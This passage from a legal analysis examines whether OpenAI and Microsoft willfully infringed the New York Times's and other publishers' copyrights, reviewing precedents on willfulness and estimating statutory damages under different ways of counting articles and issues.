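The license is more specific than anything Hecht is reported to have written. It concerns the Times, identifies the articles and limits their use, and OpenAI had to accept it to get the data. Even an engineer who didn't understand fair use could see that the corpus wasn't for commercial products. If OpenAI used the corpus to train a model it planned to sell, the Times could argue that the company knew it didn't have permission.

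The license doesn't settle the question, though. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a profit-making arm in 2019. If it got the corpus while it was still purely a nonprofit research lab, the license may have allowed the original download, and the dispute would be about what OpenAI did later. Because OpenAI's reported denial covers only fine-tuning GPT-3, the Times needs records that show which models OpenAI used the corpus for and when.

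It also has to show that violating the limit infringes copyright and doesn't merely break a contract. In *Graham v. James* (1998), the Second Circuit explained that a licensee who exceeds the scope of a license can be liable for infringement, while breaking another kind of promise may only be a breach of contract. A limit to non-commercial uses looks like a limit on scope. OpenAI could still argue that training was fair use, which needs no license. But a claim that it believed it didn't need permission is less persuasive because it had already accepted permission with conditions.

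Even if the Times wins all these points, they would help it with only some of the articles. The corpus contains about 1.8 million articles, so it covers at most about 30% of the six million that the Times is suing over. These points wouldn't help the other publishers, and they would bear on Microsoft's willfulness only if Microsoft knew about the license or also used the corpus.

Common Crawl's terms are weaker evidence of the same type. According to PPC Land, they require users to respect the terms of the websites in the archive. OpenAI may have known that in general, but an instruction to obey the terms of an enormous number of sites is easier to overlook than a license for one newspaper. Common Crawl also collects some articles from behind paywalls, because its crawler doesn't run the code that checks for a subscription. OpenAI could therefore have received paywalled articles without deliberately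 getting around a paywall, so it is harder to infer willfulness from their presence in its data alone.

### Publishers' objections and robots.txt

The Times says it raised copyright concerns with Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2023. That objection would be better evidence of willfulness than Hecht's prediction about public opinion, because it came from the owner of the articles, reached both companies and has a date. But the companies could have considered it and reasonably disagreed. It would be more damaging if someone at Microsoft wrote afterward that the Times was probably right.

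Publishers also object by blocking crawlers through robots.txt. OpenAI says two lines in this file would have kept out ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches pages for Browse. It also published its crawlers' IP addresses, which websites could use to block them more forcefully. The Intercept blocked OpenAI in January 2024, and the Times put a hard block on ChatGPT-User that April. The dates for the other plaintiffs are redacted in the public filing, according to PPC Land.

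OpenAI argues that the delay amounted to permission. It relies on *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada case about a lawyer who posted his writing online and sued when Google offered saved copies of the pages. He knew a simple tag would have prevented Google from offering the copies, and he deliberately didn't use it. The judge ruled that his silence gave Google an implied license. OpenAI says the Times was in a similar position once its employees had discussed Browse.

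New York courts have been less willing to find implied licenses. In *SmithKline Beecham v. Watson* (2000), the Second Circuit said that courts had found them only in narrow circumstances, such as when someone creates a work at another person's request and hands it over for that person to use. In *Meltwater*, the judge rejected the defendant's argument that websites had given permission by not using robots.txt. Field had also set out to create a lawsuit, while the Times may have been slow to decide how to respond to a new product.

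The implied license argument could help OpenAI on willfulness even if it fails as a defense. A company that announces its crawler, explains how to block it and obeys the blocks doesn't look reckless about owners' rights. These are facts about what OpenAI did, so it can probably present them without testifying about what it believed. OpenAI would lose much of this advantage if the publishers showed that its crawler had fetched pages after they blocked it.

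A publisher that blocks OpenAI's crawlers also gives OpenAI clear notice that it objects. Stein has compared robots.txt to a keep-off-the-grass sign, and someone who walks past such a sign can't easily claim afterward that he thought he was welcome. OpenAI's brief cites Reuters Institute research finding that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. OpenAI uses the figure to show that blocking was easy, but it also shows that OpenAI had good reason to know by then that much of the news industry objected.

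The argument is also limited to Browse, because publishers couldn't have known to block OpenAI when it collected the text for its early models. Even for Browse, blocking ChatGPT-User didn't stop Microsoft's crawler from collecting the Bing snippets that, by OpenAI's account, Browse mostly relied on.

Blocking Microsoft's crawler would also have removed publishers from Bing's search results, so a publisher that allowed it for search hadn't necessarily agreed to let Copilot use its content. In September 2023, about seven months after launching Bing Chat, Microsoft announced that websites could use existing page tags to limit how the chatbot used their content. Microsoft can cite this as evidence that it respected publishers' wishes. The publishers can respond that Microsoft offered the choice only after it had launched the product and the Times had complained. If Hecht's first warning dates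 from before the launch, it would support the publishers by showing that someone at Microsoft had foreseen the objection. Any replies from his managers would show whether they took the warning seriously.

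## How courts judged willfulness when a fair use defense failed

Courts that rejected fair use defenses have differed on whether the infringement was willful. The results depended mainly on how clear the law was at the time and whether the defendant honestly believed the copying was legal. Colorful internal messages usually mattered less than what the defendant did after a copyright owner objected.

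### Two defendants who asked a lawyer

The closest binding precedent for Judge Stein is the Second Circuit's *Twin Peaks Productions, Inc. v. Publications International, Ltd.* (1993). In October 1990, Publications International published a 128-page guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*, with detailed plot summaries of the first eight episodes and 89 lines of their dialogue. When the show's producers demanded that the company stop, it kept publishing and asked a court in Illinois to declare the book lawful. The courts in New York rejected its fair use defense because the summaries went far beyond what any legitimate commentary needed and could harm the market for the show and for other works based on it.

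The trial judge then held a hearing on willfulness alone. The publisher admitted that it had known about the copyrights and had continued after a specific warning, but said it had believed in good faith that the book was legal. Its lawyer testified that he had read the manuscript and thought it was fair use, though he had never put that opinion in writing. The company's president, Louis Weber, damaged this defense by testifying that he "hadn't thought about a TV show being copyrighted". The judge didn't believe him, because the company had been involved in a lot of litigation. He concluded that the publisher took as much as it thought it could and expected to settle for "some minor sanction". The Second Circuit upheld the finding of willfulness and an award of $120,000, apparently $15,000 for each episode.

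James Smith, the defendant in the Sixth Circuit's *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services, Inc.* (1996), did better, though he had arguably received a clearer warning. He owned a copy shop in Ann Arbor that sold "coursepacks", bound collections of assigned readings, to University of Michigan students. The publishers sued over excerpts from six books, ranging from 5% to 30% of each book. In 1991 a federal judge in Manhattan had ruled that Kinko's infringed copyright by selling coursepacks without permission, and many copy shops then started asking for it. Smith consulted a lawyer, who apparently told him that going without permission was "risky" but that the Kinko's ruling had flaws. He read about fair use in a law library, decided that the ruling was wrong, and said so in speeches and advertisements.

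The full Sixth Circuit rejected Smith's fair use defense by 8 votes to 5 but threw out the finding of willfulness. The publishers hadn't disputed that Smith honestly believed he was right, so the court considered only whether his belief was reasonable. It called fair use "one of the most unsettled areas of the law" and pointed out that its own judges disagreed about the case. A three-judge panel had earlier sided with Smith. The trial court had awarded $5,000 per book, or $30,000 in all, and the Sixth Circuit told it to reconsider that amount because the finding of willfulness might have increased it.

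Smith was more open than Weber, which probably helped him. He had campaigned publicly for his view of the law, so it would have been hard to argue that he didn't hold it. OpenAI can't present itself as Smith did, because it has given up its good-faith defense. Microsoft still could, but it might have to reveal its lawyers' advice, and the publishers would use Hecht's "mockery" remark to challenge its sincerity.

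The Sixth Circuit's approach would help both companies in another way, because it treated the reasonableness of Smith's belief as essentially a legal question, which a judge can decide when nobody disputes the facts. If Stein did the same, he could rule that the companies' view of pretraining was reasonable before a jury saw any of Hecht's documents. But he doesn't have to follow the Sixth Circuit, and that ruling might not be enough if the publishers also disputed the companies' honesty.

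A more recent case also shows that a failed fair use defense doesn't automatically make infringement willful. Zillow, the real estate website, made a photography company's pictures searchable on Digs, its home design site. The Ninth Circuit's *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2023) recounts that, in an earlier appeal, the court held that this wasn't fair use but reversed a jury's finding that Zillow willfully infringed 2,700 of the photos. The court also sent the statutory damages back for reconsideration.

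### MP3.com's new service and an old legal question

A new technology doesn't always raise a new legal question. In January 2000 MP3.com launched a service that let people listen to their CDs from any computer with an internet connection. The company had bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them onto its servers, and it played those copies to subscribers. To get access to a CD, a subscriber either put it in a computer for a few seconds to show that they owned it or bought it from a partner store.

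In *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc.* (2000), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled against MP3.com less than four months after its service launched. He wrote that online communication "may create difficult legal issues; but not in this case", and called the fair use defense "indefensible". MP3.com had argued that its service was transformative because people no longer had to carry their CDs around. Rakoff thought it merely sent the same recordings through another medium. He cited a 1998 decision in which the Second Circuit rejected a fair use defense from a company that retransmitted radio broadcasts over telephone lines.

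Rakoff held a separate trial on willfulness, at which MP3.com's chief, Michael Robertson, gave long and difficult testimony, according to Hits Daily Double's *MP3.com Trial*. MP3.com also wanted the head of Seagram, Universal's parent company, to testify in support of its allegations about Universal's intentions, but Rakoff ruled that this testimony was irrelevant to whether MP3.com had acted willfully. On that reasoning, Microsoft couldn't answer a charge of willfulness by showing that the Times had its own plans for AI.

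On September 6, 2000, Rakoff found the infringement willful and ordered MP3.com to pay Universal $25,000 per CD, CNNfn (2000) reported that day. Out-Law News quotes him as saying that the "potential for huge profits" online had tempted an "otherwise generally responsible company" to break the law, and would tempt others if he set damages too low. Universal had asked for as much as $450 million, but Rakoff chose a smaller amount, partly because MP3.com had acted more responsibly than other internet startups, according to Pollstar's *MP3.com Loses Copyright Case*.

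The two sides still disagreed about the number of CDs. MP3.com counted at most 4,700, which would have cost it about $118 million, while Universal's figure of nearly 10,000 would have brought the total close to $250 million. They settled, and the court entered a judgment for $53.4 million. Four other record companies had already settled for about $20 million each.

Samuelson and Wheatland (2009), in *Statutory Damages in Copyright Law*, call Rakoff's award grossly excessive because there was no evidence that Universal had lost money or that MP3.com had profited. They also argue that courts find willfulness too readily, often imposing the higher damages that Congress meant for "exceptional cases" on defendants who merely should have known that they were infringing.

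The $25,000 award was below the maximum for ordinary infringement, which was $30,000 at the time. The awards per work in *Twin Peaks* and the coursepack case were also within the ordinary range, when the maximum was $20,000. The Second Circuit said that the *Twin Peaks* award would have been permissible without willfulness, but it still reviewed the willfulness finding because that finding might have influenced the amount and the decision to award attorney's fees. So a finding of willfulness can cost a defendant money even when the award doesn't exceed the ordinary maximum.

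A finding of willfulness can also help other copyright owners. In a later suit, Rakoff's 2001 *Memorandum and Order* barred MP3.com from denying that its service had infringed willfully. If the Times won such a finding against Microsoft, other publishers might try to use it in the same way. They would have to show that the finding covered the same conduct. That would be easier if it was based on how Copilot works than if it was based on something specific to the Times, such as its complaint to the companies in 2023.

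The MP3.com comparison fits grounding better than pretraining, on which the law was much less settled. If Copilot gives readers long passages of an article, it delivers the same expression by another means, much as MP3.com did with whole recordings.

### Robertson's second company

Robertson was soon sued again, this time over MP3tunes, an online music storage service he founded in 2005. A companion site, sideload.com, helped users find free songs on the web and save copies to their accounts. Each saved song also became available to other users. Record companies and music publishers filed the case as *Capitol Records v. MP3tunes*, and the Second Circuit decided the appeal in 2016 as *EMI Christian Music Group, Inc. v. MP3tunes, LLC*.

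The appeal was mainly about a safe harbor in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, not fair use. The safe harbor protects online services from liability for material their users store. A service can lose this protection if it fails to act after learning of particular infringing files or of facts that make the infringement obvious. The case therefore offers more guidance on what counts as knowledge than on whether a mistaken belief in fair use can excuse an infringer.

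The evidence included a recruiting message for MP3tunes, at least as quotable as Hecht's, in which Robertson wrote, "Largest copyright infringer of all time back at it again." He was apparently joking about the publicity his return would bring. The Second Circuit included the message in its account of the facts but relied on more ordinary evidence in its reasoning. Robertson's staff made a list of sites with free songs for employees to copy, and one employee noted that a site on it seemed to contain "mainly pirated music". Executives also saved songs from such sites. The company received takedown notices about infringing links but didn't try to find out which users kept creating them.

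A jury awarded about $48 million, including $7.5 million in punitive damages against Robertson. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $750,000 and set aside the jury's findings that MP3tunes had known about, or deliberately ignored, infringement of Beatles songs and of major-label MP3s that users had saved before 2007. The Second Circuit restored both findings, but MP3tunes had gone bankrupt by then. Pryor Cashman's *Second Circuit Reinstates 42 Million Jury Verdict*, an announcement from EMI's law firm, puts the value of the restored verdict at $42 million.

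The court's reasoning about the older MP3s helps the publishers. Robertson knew that the major labels hadn't sold music in that format before 2007, so a jury could conclude that he knew the free copies were unauthorized, without proof that he had thought about each song. Similarly, Hecht's statement that almost nobody had meant their content for AI training covers an enormous group of works without naming any. But in Robertson's case, the lack of permission made the infringement obvious, because there was no serious argument that people could share whole songs without it. Microsoft can accept everything Hecht wrote about permission and still argue that it didn't need permission.

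### The YouTube emails

*Viacom v. YouTube* was also a safe harbor case. Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube and its owner, Google, in 2007. Viacom and a group of other copyright owners led by English soccer's Premier League complained about roughly 79,000 clips that users had uploaded. Viacom's summary judgment papers contained embarrassing emails that were widely reported when they became public in 2010. In one from 2005, YouTube founder Steve Chen told another founder, Jawed Karim, to stop putting "stolen videos" on the site.

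Judge Louis Stanton accepted that a jury could find the companies had known about infringing clips and "welcomed" them. He still ruled for YouTube, because knowing that infringement was common didn't mean knowing which clips infringed, and YouTube had quickly removed the clips that owners identified.

In *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), the Second Circuit agreed that the safe harbor depends on knowledge of specific infringements, but it sent the case back because a jury could find that YouTube had such knowledge. Some of the evidence was employees' estimates of how much of the site's material was under copyright, which gave little information about any one clip. Other messages were more specific. In a March 2006 report, for example, Karim listed well-known shows still available on the site, including *South Park* and *The Daily Show*, both owned by Viacom.

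After the case returned to Stanton, Viacom argued that the evidence of willful blindness should prevent another ruling without a trial, but Stanton ruled for YouTube again in 2013. The parties settled in 2014, before the appeals court decided a second appeal, reportedly without any payment. YouTube never paid a damages judgment, and the court never had to decide whether YouTube had infringed willfully.

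The reported excerpts of Hecht's remarks name no publisher or article, so they are closer to the YouTube emails that showed only a general awareness of infringement than to Karim's list. But Microsoft can't simply apply the YouTube rule to its own copying. The Second Circuit required specific knowledge because a service can remove a file only if it knows which one to remove, and that reason doesn't apply to a company whose own crawler copied the pages. Requiring proof that such a company knew about each article would also give the most protection to whoever copied the most, which a court is unlikely to accept.

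### Comparing Hecht's documents with the evidence in these cases

The reported excerpts from Hecht's documents are weaker evidence of willfulness than the courts had in *Twin Peaks* or *MP3tunes*. They don't come from a copyright owner or a lawyer, and they don't show that Microsoft ignored a particular objection. They most resemble the advice Smith received about his coursepacks, but his lawyer was discussing the exact practice he was later sued for, after a court had ruled against it. If that warning didn't make Smith a willful infringer, a scientist's general worry about AI training probably wouldn't prove willfulness by itself.

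The coursepack case might help Microsoft less than this comparison suggests, because the publishers have a Microsoft director's apparent doubts in writing, while nobody had evidence that Smith privately doubted his own argument. If a senior executive had agreed with Hecht and approved the copying anyway, Microsoft would look more like Weber's company, whose claim of good faith the judge rejected.

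These defendants were also much smaller than Microsoft. Smith owned his copy shop, and Weber and Robertson ran their companies, so the courts readily attributed their knowledge to their businesses, but Hecht is one of many directors at Microsoft. MP3.com had also bought and copied each CD, while a crawler can collect millions of articles without anyone choosing them individually.

The objection the Times says it made in April 2023 is closer to the warning in *Twin Peaks*, because Microsoft kept operating Bing Chat afterward. As with Weber and Smith, the outcome would then depend largely on whether Microsoft's managers honestly and reasonably believed they could continue.

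## Calculating statutory damages with and without willfulness

If the publishers prove infringement and ask for statutory damages, the court counts the eligible works, a jury chooses an amount per work from a range in the statute, and the judge checks whether the total is too high. A finding of willfulness raises only the top of the range. With millions of newspaper articles in dispute, the number of eligible works matters far more than willfulness, and that number depends mostly on whether each article or each day's paper counts as one work.

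### The range for each work

A copyright owner can choose between statutory damages and compensation for its actual losses plus the infringer's profits. It can make that choice as late as just before final judgment, so the publishers can first see how their evidence of lost readers and licensing fees holds up at trial. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) asks for both and puts the total in the billions of dollars.

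17 U.S.C. § 504 sets ordinary statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work. If the owner proves willful infringement, the maximum rises to $150,000 but the minimum stays at $750, so a jury could find that Microsoft infringed willfully and still award $750 per article.

An infringer that proves it had no reason to think it was infringing can ask for as little as $200 per work. OpenAI has given up that argument. Microsoft apparently hasn't, but would have trouble making it. Section 401(d), in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 4*, bars most defendants from claiming innocence if the published copies they had access to carried a proper copyright notice. A single notice for a whole newspaper covers the articles in it.

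### Which articles are eligible

Under section 412, a copyright owner can't get statutory damages for a published work if the infringement began before the work was registered with the Copyright Office, unless the owner registered it within three months of publication. Suppose a website publishes an article in January 2020, OpenAI copies it in June, and the website registers it the following year. The website can still sue for its losses and OpenAI's profits, but it can't collect even the $750 minimum or recover its attorney's fees. Registering before OpenAI's next round of training usually wouldn't help, because courts in New York treat a continuing series of infringements as starting with the first one.

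The New York Times says it has registered its print edition every day for over 100 years, which should cover most of its articles. Publishers that work mainly online may have more gaps in registration, because until July 2024 the Copyright Office had no group registration designed for news websites that change throughout the day. OpenAI disputes the registration or ownership of millions of the asserted works.

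Registering a newspaper doesn't give the publisher ownership of everything in it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), six freelancers sued over 21 articles they had written for the Times and two other publications. The publishers had registered each edition as a whole, and the freelancers had registered their own articles. The Court ruled that the publishers had infringed the freelancers' copyrights by putting the articles in electronic databases. The Times therefore can't collect damages for a freelance article or a wire story unless it acquired the copyright.

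Some of the articles are also very old. Works from 1928 were the oldest published works still generally under copyright when the Times sued in December 2023, and their protection ended a few days later. Copying them after that wasn't infringement, although earlier copying still counts. Copyright in anything published before 1964 also had to be renewed after 28 years. This could matter a lot, since two-thirds of the Times articles appeared before 1981.

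The publishers then have to prove copying. They assert more than 10.8 million works, but OpenAI says that the publishers' own experts put the number used in its training at only 6.3 million. Some of the other 4.5 million could still count if the publishers show that a defendant copied them at another stage, such as grounding. How closely two texts must match is also open to argument. PPC Land reports that Ziff Davis treats a text as an exact copy if it passes a 95% test of shared words, and uses a looser test for revised versions.

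The age of the copying does not necessarily bar damages. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue, but the Supreme Court held in *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024) that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages for older infringement.

### Counting articles or issues

Under section 504(c), "all the parts of a compilation" count as one work. Copyright law defines compilations to include collective works, such as an issue of a periodical. Read literally, the statute allows one award for each day's Times, however many articles it contained.

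The main precedent for that reading is the Second Circuit's *Bryant v. Media Right Productions, Inc.* (2010), in which a distributor sold two ten-song albums online without permission. The albums' owners wanted a separate award for each song from each of two infringers, 40 in all, and demanded more than $1 million over sales that brought in less than $600. The court allowed one award per album from each infringer, or four in all, and upheld a total of $2,400.

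The court said each album was one work because the owners had chosen to issue albums, even if each song had its own copyright or customers could buy the songs one at a time. Microsoft and OpenAI can argue that the Times likewise chose to issue a daily newspaper and to register each edition as a whole.

Four other federal appeals courts would have asked whether each part had "independent economic value". The Times could probably pass that test, since it says a business can pay about ten dollars for a license to photocopy a single article. But in *Bryant*, the Second Circuit refused to adopt the test because the statute contains no such exception.

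The publishers have asked Stein to rule that damages run per article, and PayAuthors reports that they argued the point again in October. In its September motion for a ruling that it isn't liable at all, OpenAI cites neither *Bryant* nor section 504.

The publishers' best argument is that they issue articles separately as well as together. In *EMI Christian Music Grp., Inc. v. MP3tunes, LLC*, the Second Circuit allowed a separate award for each song that the record companies had released both as a single and on an album. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Another Tortured DMCA Online Safe Harbor Ruling*, suggests that the decision leaves little of *Bryant*, because record companies now release almost every song as a single.

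News publishing has changed in much the same way. Each article on the Times's website has its own address, and a reader can open it without the rest of that day's paper. The companies could reasonably respond that the Times mostly sells subscriptions, not individual articles. But *Bryant* focused on how the owner issued the works, and a publisher can issue an article separately without charging for it separately.

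The decision about the singles is harder to apply to articles that first appeared only in print. Under the jury instruction in that case, what mattered was the songs' status on the date of infringement. That helps the Times because, long before ChatGPT, it had put articles going back to 1851 into a digital archive where readers could find them individually. But the Times also offers TimesMachine, a digital replica of whole issues from 1851 to 2002, so each side can cite a Times product to support its way of counting.

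OpenAI can't turn the articles into one work by putting them in a single dataset. In the *Twin Peaks* case, the publisher had combined eight episodes in one book, and the court still allowed eight awards because the show's producers had issued the episodes separately.

Decisions from elsewhere add little. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ordered a new damages trial in a music case because the trial court had counted songs instead of albums, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *UMG Recordings v. Grande Communications Networks, LLC*. In *Grande Communications Networks, LLC v. UMG Recordings, Incorporated, et al* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated that judgment because of *Cox*. *Cox* wasn't about how to count works, so the Fifth Circuit's reasoning on that question may still persuade other judges.

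The publishers seem to have the better argument for articles they put online individually, while *Bryant* remains a serious obstacle for the print archive. Stein could also rule differently for different publishers. The Intercept has always published online, so it has no daily issues to count. The companies would have to propose another unit, such as one day's version of the website, and would have a harder time showing that readers ever received that as a single work.

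### What the numbers look like for the Times

The Times's 6,030,928 articles date from 1928 to 2024, a span of about 35,400 days. The paper published slightly fewer issues than that because strikes sometimes halted publication. The amounts below are calculations, not forecasts, and the top two rows assume that the Times wins on every work it asserts.

| What counts as a work | Number of works | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000, if willful |
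|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each Times article | 6,030,928 | $4.5 billion | $181 billion | $905 billion |
| Each daily issue | About 35,400 | $27 million | $1.06 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Articles from before 1981 by issue, later ones individually | About 2 million | $1.5 billion | $61 billion | $304 billion |
| Each article in the Annotated Corpus | About 1.8 million | $1.35 billion | $54 billion | $270 billion |
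| Each issue in the Annotated Corpus | About 7,500 | $5.6 million | $224 million | $1.1 billion |

Counting articles instead of issues as works multiplies the Times's damages by about 170, while willfulness multiplies the maximum by five and does not change the minimum. If every issue counts as one work, the most the Times could get for willful infringement is $5.3 billion. If every article counts as one, it would get at least $4.5 billion, even if nobody at either company knew the copying might be illegal.

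The third row uses 1981 as the dividing year because OpenAI has published the share of articles from before then, which makes it possible to estimate a split result. The year has no legal significance. A judge who wanted to count print-only articles by issue might instead choose 1996, when the Times launched its news website.

The eligibility rules would greatly reduce the article-by-article count. OpenAI doesn't say in its public brief how many of the 6.3 million works used in training belong to the Times. If the Times's share shrank in the same proportion as the whole list, about 3.5 million articles would remain, and statutory damages would range from a minimum of $2.6 billion to a maximum of $528 billion if the infringement was willful. If a quarter of those articles were then ruled out because of late registration, lack of ownership or expired copyright, the minimum would fall to about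 $2 billion.

These rules might barely reduce the number of works if each issue counts as one. An average issue contains about 170 of the asserted articles, and an issue counts if a company copied even one eligible article from it. Whole issues would drop out only if the ineligible or uncopied articles were concentrated in particular years. That is possible for the older decades, because ordinary web pages probably contain less of the Times's early archive.

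A jury could also find that only some of the infringement was willful. If it decided that OpenAI knowingly violated the non-commercial license on the Annotated Corpus but otherwise acted in good faith, the maximum would be $150,000 for each of the 1.8 million articles in the corpus and $30,000 for each of the other 4.2 million. That comes to about $397 billion, less than half of the $905 billion in the table.

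If Stein decides that pretraining was fair use, the table doesn't apply, and only articles that a company unlawfully copied in some other way would count. If each of the 59,545 Copilot conversations that shared at least 16 words with news content infringed a different article, Microsoft would owe the publishers a combined $45 million to $1.8 billion, or up to $8.9 billion if it infringed willfully. The real count could be lower, because many conversations may have used the same popular articles or copied too little to infringe. It could be higher, because Copilot may have copied articles while preparing answers that didn't repeat 16 words of them.

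### Choosing an amount within the range

Under the statute, the court awards whatever it "considers just", which gives little guidance when the highest ordinary award is 40 times the lowest. *Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements*, an article in the Texas Law Review, criticizes this lack of guidance, as do Samuelson and Wheatland.

Either side can insist that a jury set the amount. The Supreme Court established that right in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998), after a judge had ordered a television station owner to pay $20,000 for each of 440 episodes, or $8.8 million. A jury then set the damages at $72,000 per episode, or $31.7 million. In *Reservoir Media Management Inc. v. Craze Productions et al* (2015), a judge in the Southern District of New York ruled without a trial that the defendants had infringed but left the amount to a jury.

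A judge may be able to set statutory damages without a jury if the copyright owner asks only for the minimum. In *BMG Music v. Gonzalez* (2005), the Seventh Circuit approved a judge's award of $750 for each of 30 songs. If Stein followed that approach and ruled for the Times on liability, the number of works and their ownership, he could order the minimum award himself. The Times might prefer a guaranteed award of a few billion dollars to a trial, though the companies would certainly appeal.

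Juries in New York consider six factors, which the Second Circuit listed in *Bryant*:

- the infringer's state of mind
- the expenses it saved and the profits it made
- the revenue the owner lost
- the need to deter the infringer and others
- the infringer's cooperation in providing evidence of the material's value
- the conduct and attitude of both sides

Because state of mind is on the list, Hecht's documents could increase the damages even if the jury doesn't find willfulness. A juror might decide that Microsoft reasonably believed in its fair use defense but should pay more than the minimum because one of its own directors had warned about the practice. At the Times's full count of 6 million articles, raising the award from $750 to $1,000 per article would add about $1.5 billion.

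In arguing about the expenses they saved, the companies would compare the $750 minimum with the ten-dollar photocopying license. The Times would prefer to cite its license for posting one article on a commercial website for up to a year, which costs several thousand dollars, according to its complaint. Neither license covers AI training, and a company buying millions of articles would expect a much lower price for each one.

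The companies would cite Goldfarb's traffic study on lost revenue and point to the sports results and television schedule among the asserted works. A jury that accepted those points might choose $750 for every work. It could also set different amounts for a long investigation and a snow report, but it couldn't realistically discuss six million articles one by one, so lawyers would probably ask for a single amount per work or propose a few categories.

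OpenAI's behavior in discovery could also affect the damages. If the publishers prove their accusation that OpenAI destroyed chat logs, they could argue that it failed to cooperate. OpenAI would answer that the logs mostly record what its models produced, not what the articles were worth.

### One award or two for the same article

A company owes one statutory award per work, however many times it copied that work, according to a congressional report reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*. If OpenAI used a 2005 article to train GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the Times could collect only one award from OpenAI for that article.

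Two companies that are jointly liable for infringing a work owe one award between them. The Times could collect all of it from either company, and the companies could then argue about how to divide it. If the Times proves that OpenAI and Microsoft jointly infringed its articles by training models on Microsoft's supercomputer, it can hold Microsoft responsible for that training, but it still gets only one award per article for the training.

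Tashman's *Statutory Damages* explains that separate infringers can owe separate awards. In *Bryant*, one infringer paid $200 per album and the other $1,000 per album for the same two albums. If OpenAI infringed an article in training and Microsoft separately infringed it through Copilot, the Times could ask for an award from each. The minimum would double to about $9 billion only if the Times proved that Microsoft separately infringed all six million articles.

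The statute doesn't specify which maximum applies when two companies are jointly liable for one award and only one infringed willfully. If the jury found that Microsoft had ignored Hecht's warnings but that OpenAI had never seen them, OpenAI would object to sharing an award of $150,000 per article. Stein would probably ask the jury for separate findings about each company, so that an appeals court could correct the amount without ordering a new trial.

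In *Arista Records v. Lime Group* (2011), record companies wanted a separate award from the file-sharing company LimeWire for every user who had infringed each song. Judge Kimba Wood, who had written the *Bryant* opinion while temporarily assigned to the appeals court, rejected this request, partly because the total could have reached absurd levels. The publishers' request for an award per article is much more ordinary, but the case shows that a judge in Manhattan may consider the total when interpreting section 504.

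### Constitutional limits on the total

A jury award can fall within the statutory range and still violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court's test comes from *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), in which two passengers each won $75 after a railroad overcharged them by 66 cents. The Court upheld the awards, saying that a statutory penalty is unconstitutional only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable".

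The railroad paid more than 100 times the overcharge. By that standard, $750 for an article with a $10 photocopying license doesn't look unconstitutional. It is harder to say whether an amount acceptable for one work is still acceptable when a court multiplies it by six million.

Courts have suggested that the number of works in a suit can affect the damages for each one. In *Capitol Records v. Thomas-Rasset* (2012), the Eighth Circuit upheld an award of $222,000 against a woman who had shared 24 songs online, or $9,250 per song. But the court also said that the total matters as well as the amount per song, and that a jury might have chosen a lower amount per song if the record companies had sued over 1,000 recordings.

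The Second Circuit similarly suggested in *Parker v. Time Warner Entertainment* (2003) that due process might require a judge to reduce a very large total of statutory damages. That privacy suit could have brought $1,000 for each of about 12 million cable subscribers. The court didn't say how large the reduction should be, and its remark doesn't bind Stein because the court was deciding whether the subscribers could sue as a group.

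Even a minimum award may be unconstitutionally large. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million illegal robocalls. At the legal minimum of $500 each, the company owed $925 million. The Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to reconsider whether the total was constitutional, even though Congress had set the amount per call. Microsoft and OpenAI could challenge a $4.5 billion minimum on the same ground.

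The publishers would respond that the total is large because the companies copied millions of articles, and that a discount for large-scale copying would reward the worst infringers. They could also point out that a few billion dollars wouldn't ruin Microsoft. This argument is much weaker near the top of the table, where an award of $905 billion would be more than three times Microsoft's fiscal 2025 revenue and no judge is likely to let it stand.

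Willfulness might also matter here because a very large award is easier to justify against a company that knew it was breaking the law. But if a judge is going to cut the award anyway, it matters little in practice whether the maximum was $181 billion or $905 billion. A higher maximum would matter more if the court counted issues, because the Times could then get more than $1.06 billion only by proving willfulness, and even the $5.3 billion maximum might survive review.

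### The Anthropic settlement as a comparison

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion, the largest known payment in an AI copyright case. This came to about $3,000 a book for roughly 482,000 books. Anthropic had downloaded far more pirated copies than that, but many were duplicates, and the settlement included only books that their owners had registered in time.

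Anthropic paid about four times the statutory minimum per book, or about a tenth of the ordinary maximum and a fiftieth of the maximum for willful infringement. If it had lost at trial, it would have owed at least $362 million for those books, and as much as $72 billion if the jury had found willfulness. Anthropic had already lost on fair use for its pirated library, so it was in a worse position than Microsoft and OpenAI are now.

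At $3,000 per work, the Times would get about $18 billion if the court counts each article as a work, or about $106 million if it counts each issue. The higher amount is an implausible settlement because a newspaper article usually costs less than a book to produce and license. The lower amount might not satisfy the Times, which spends nearly $2 billion a year producing its work.

A settlement doesn't have to fall within the statutory range. If Microsoft and the Times settled for $1.5 billion, the amount Anthropic paid, it would come to about $249 for each Times article, a third of the minimum a court would have to award for ordinary infringement.
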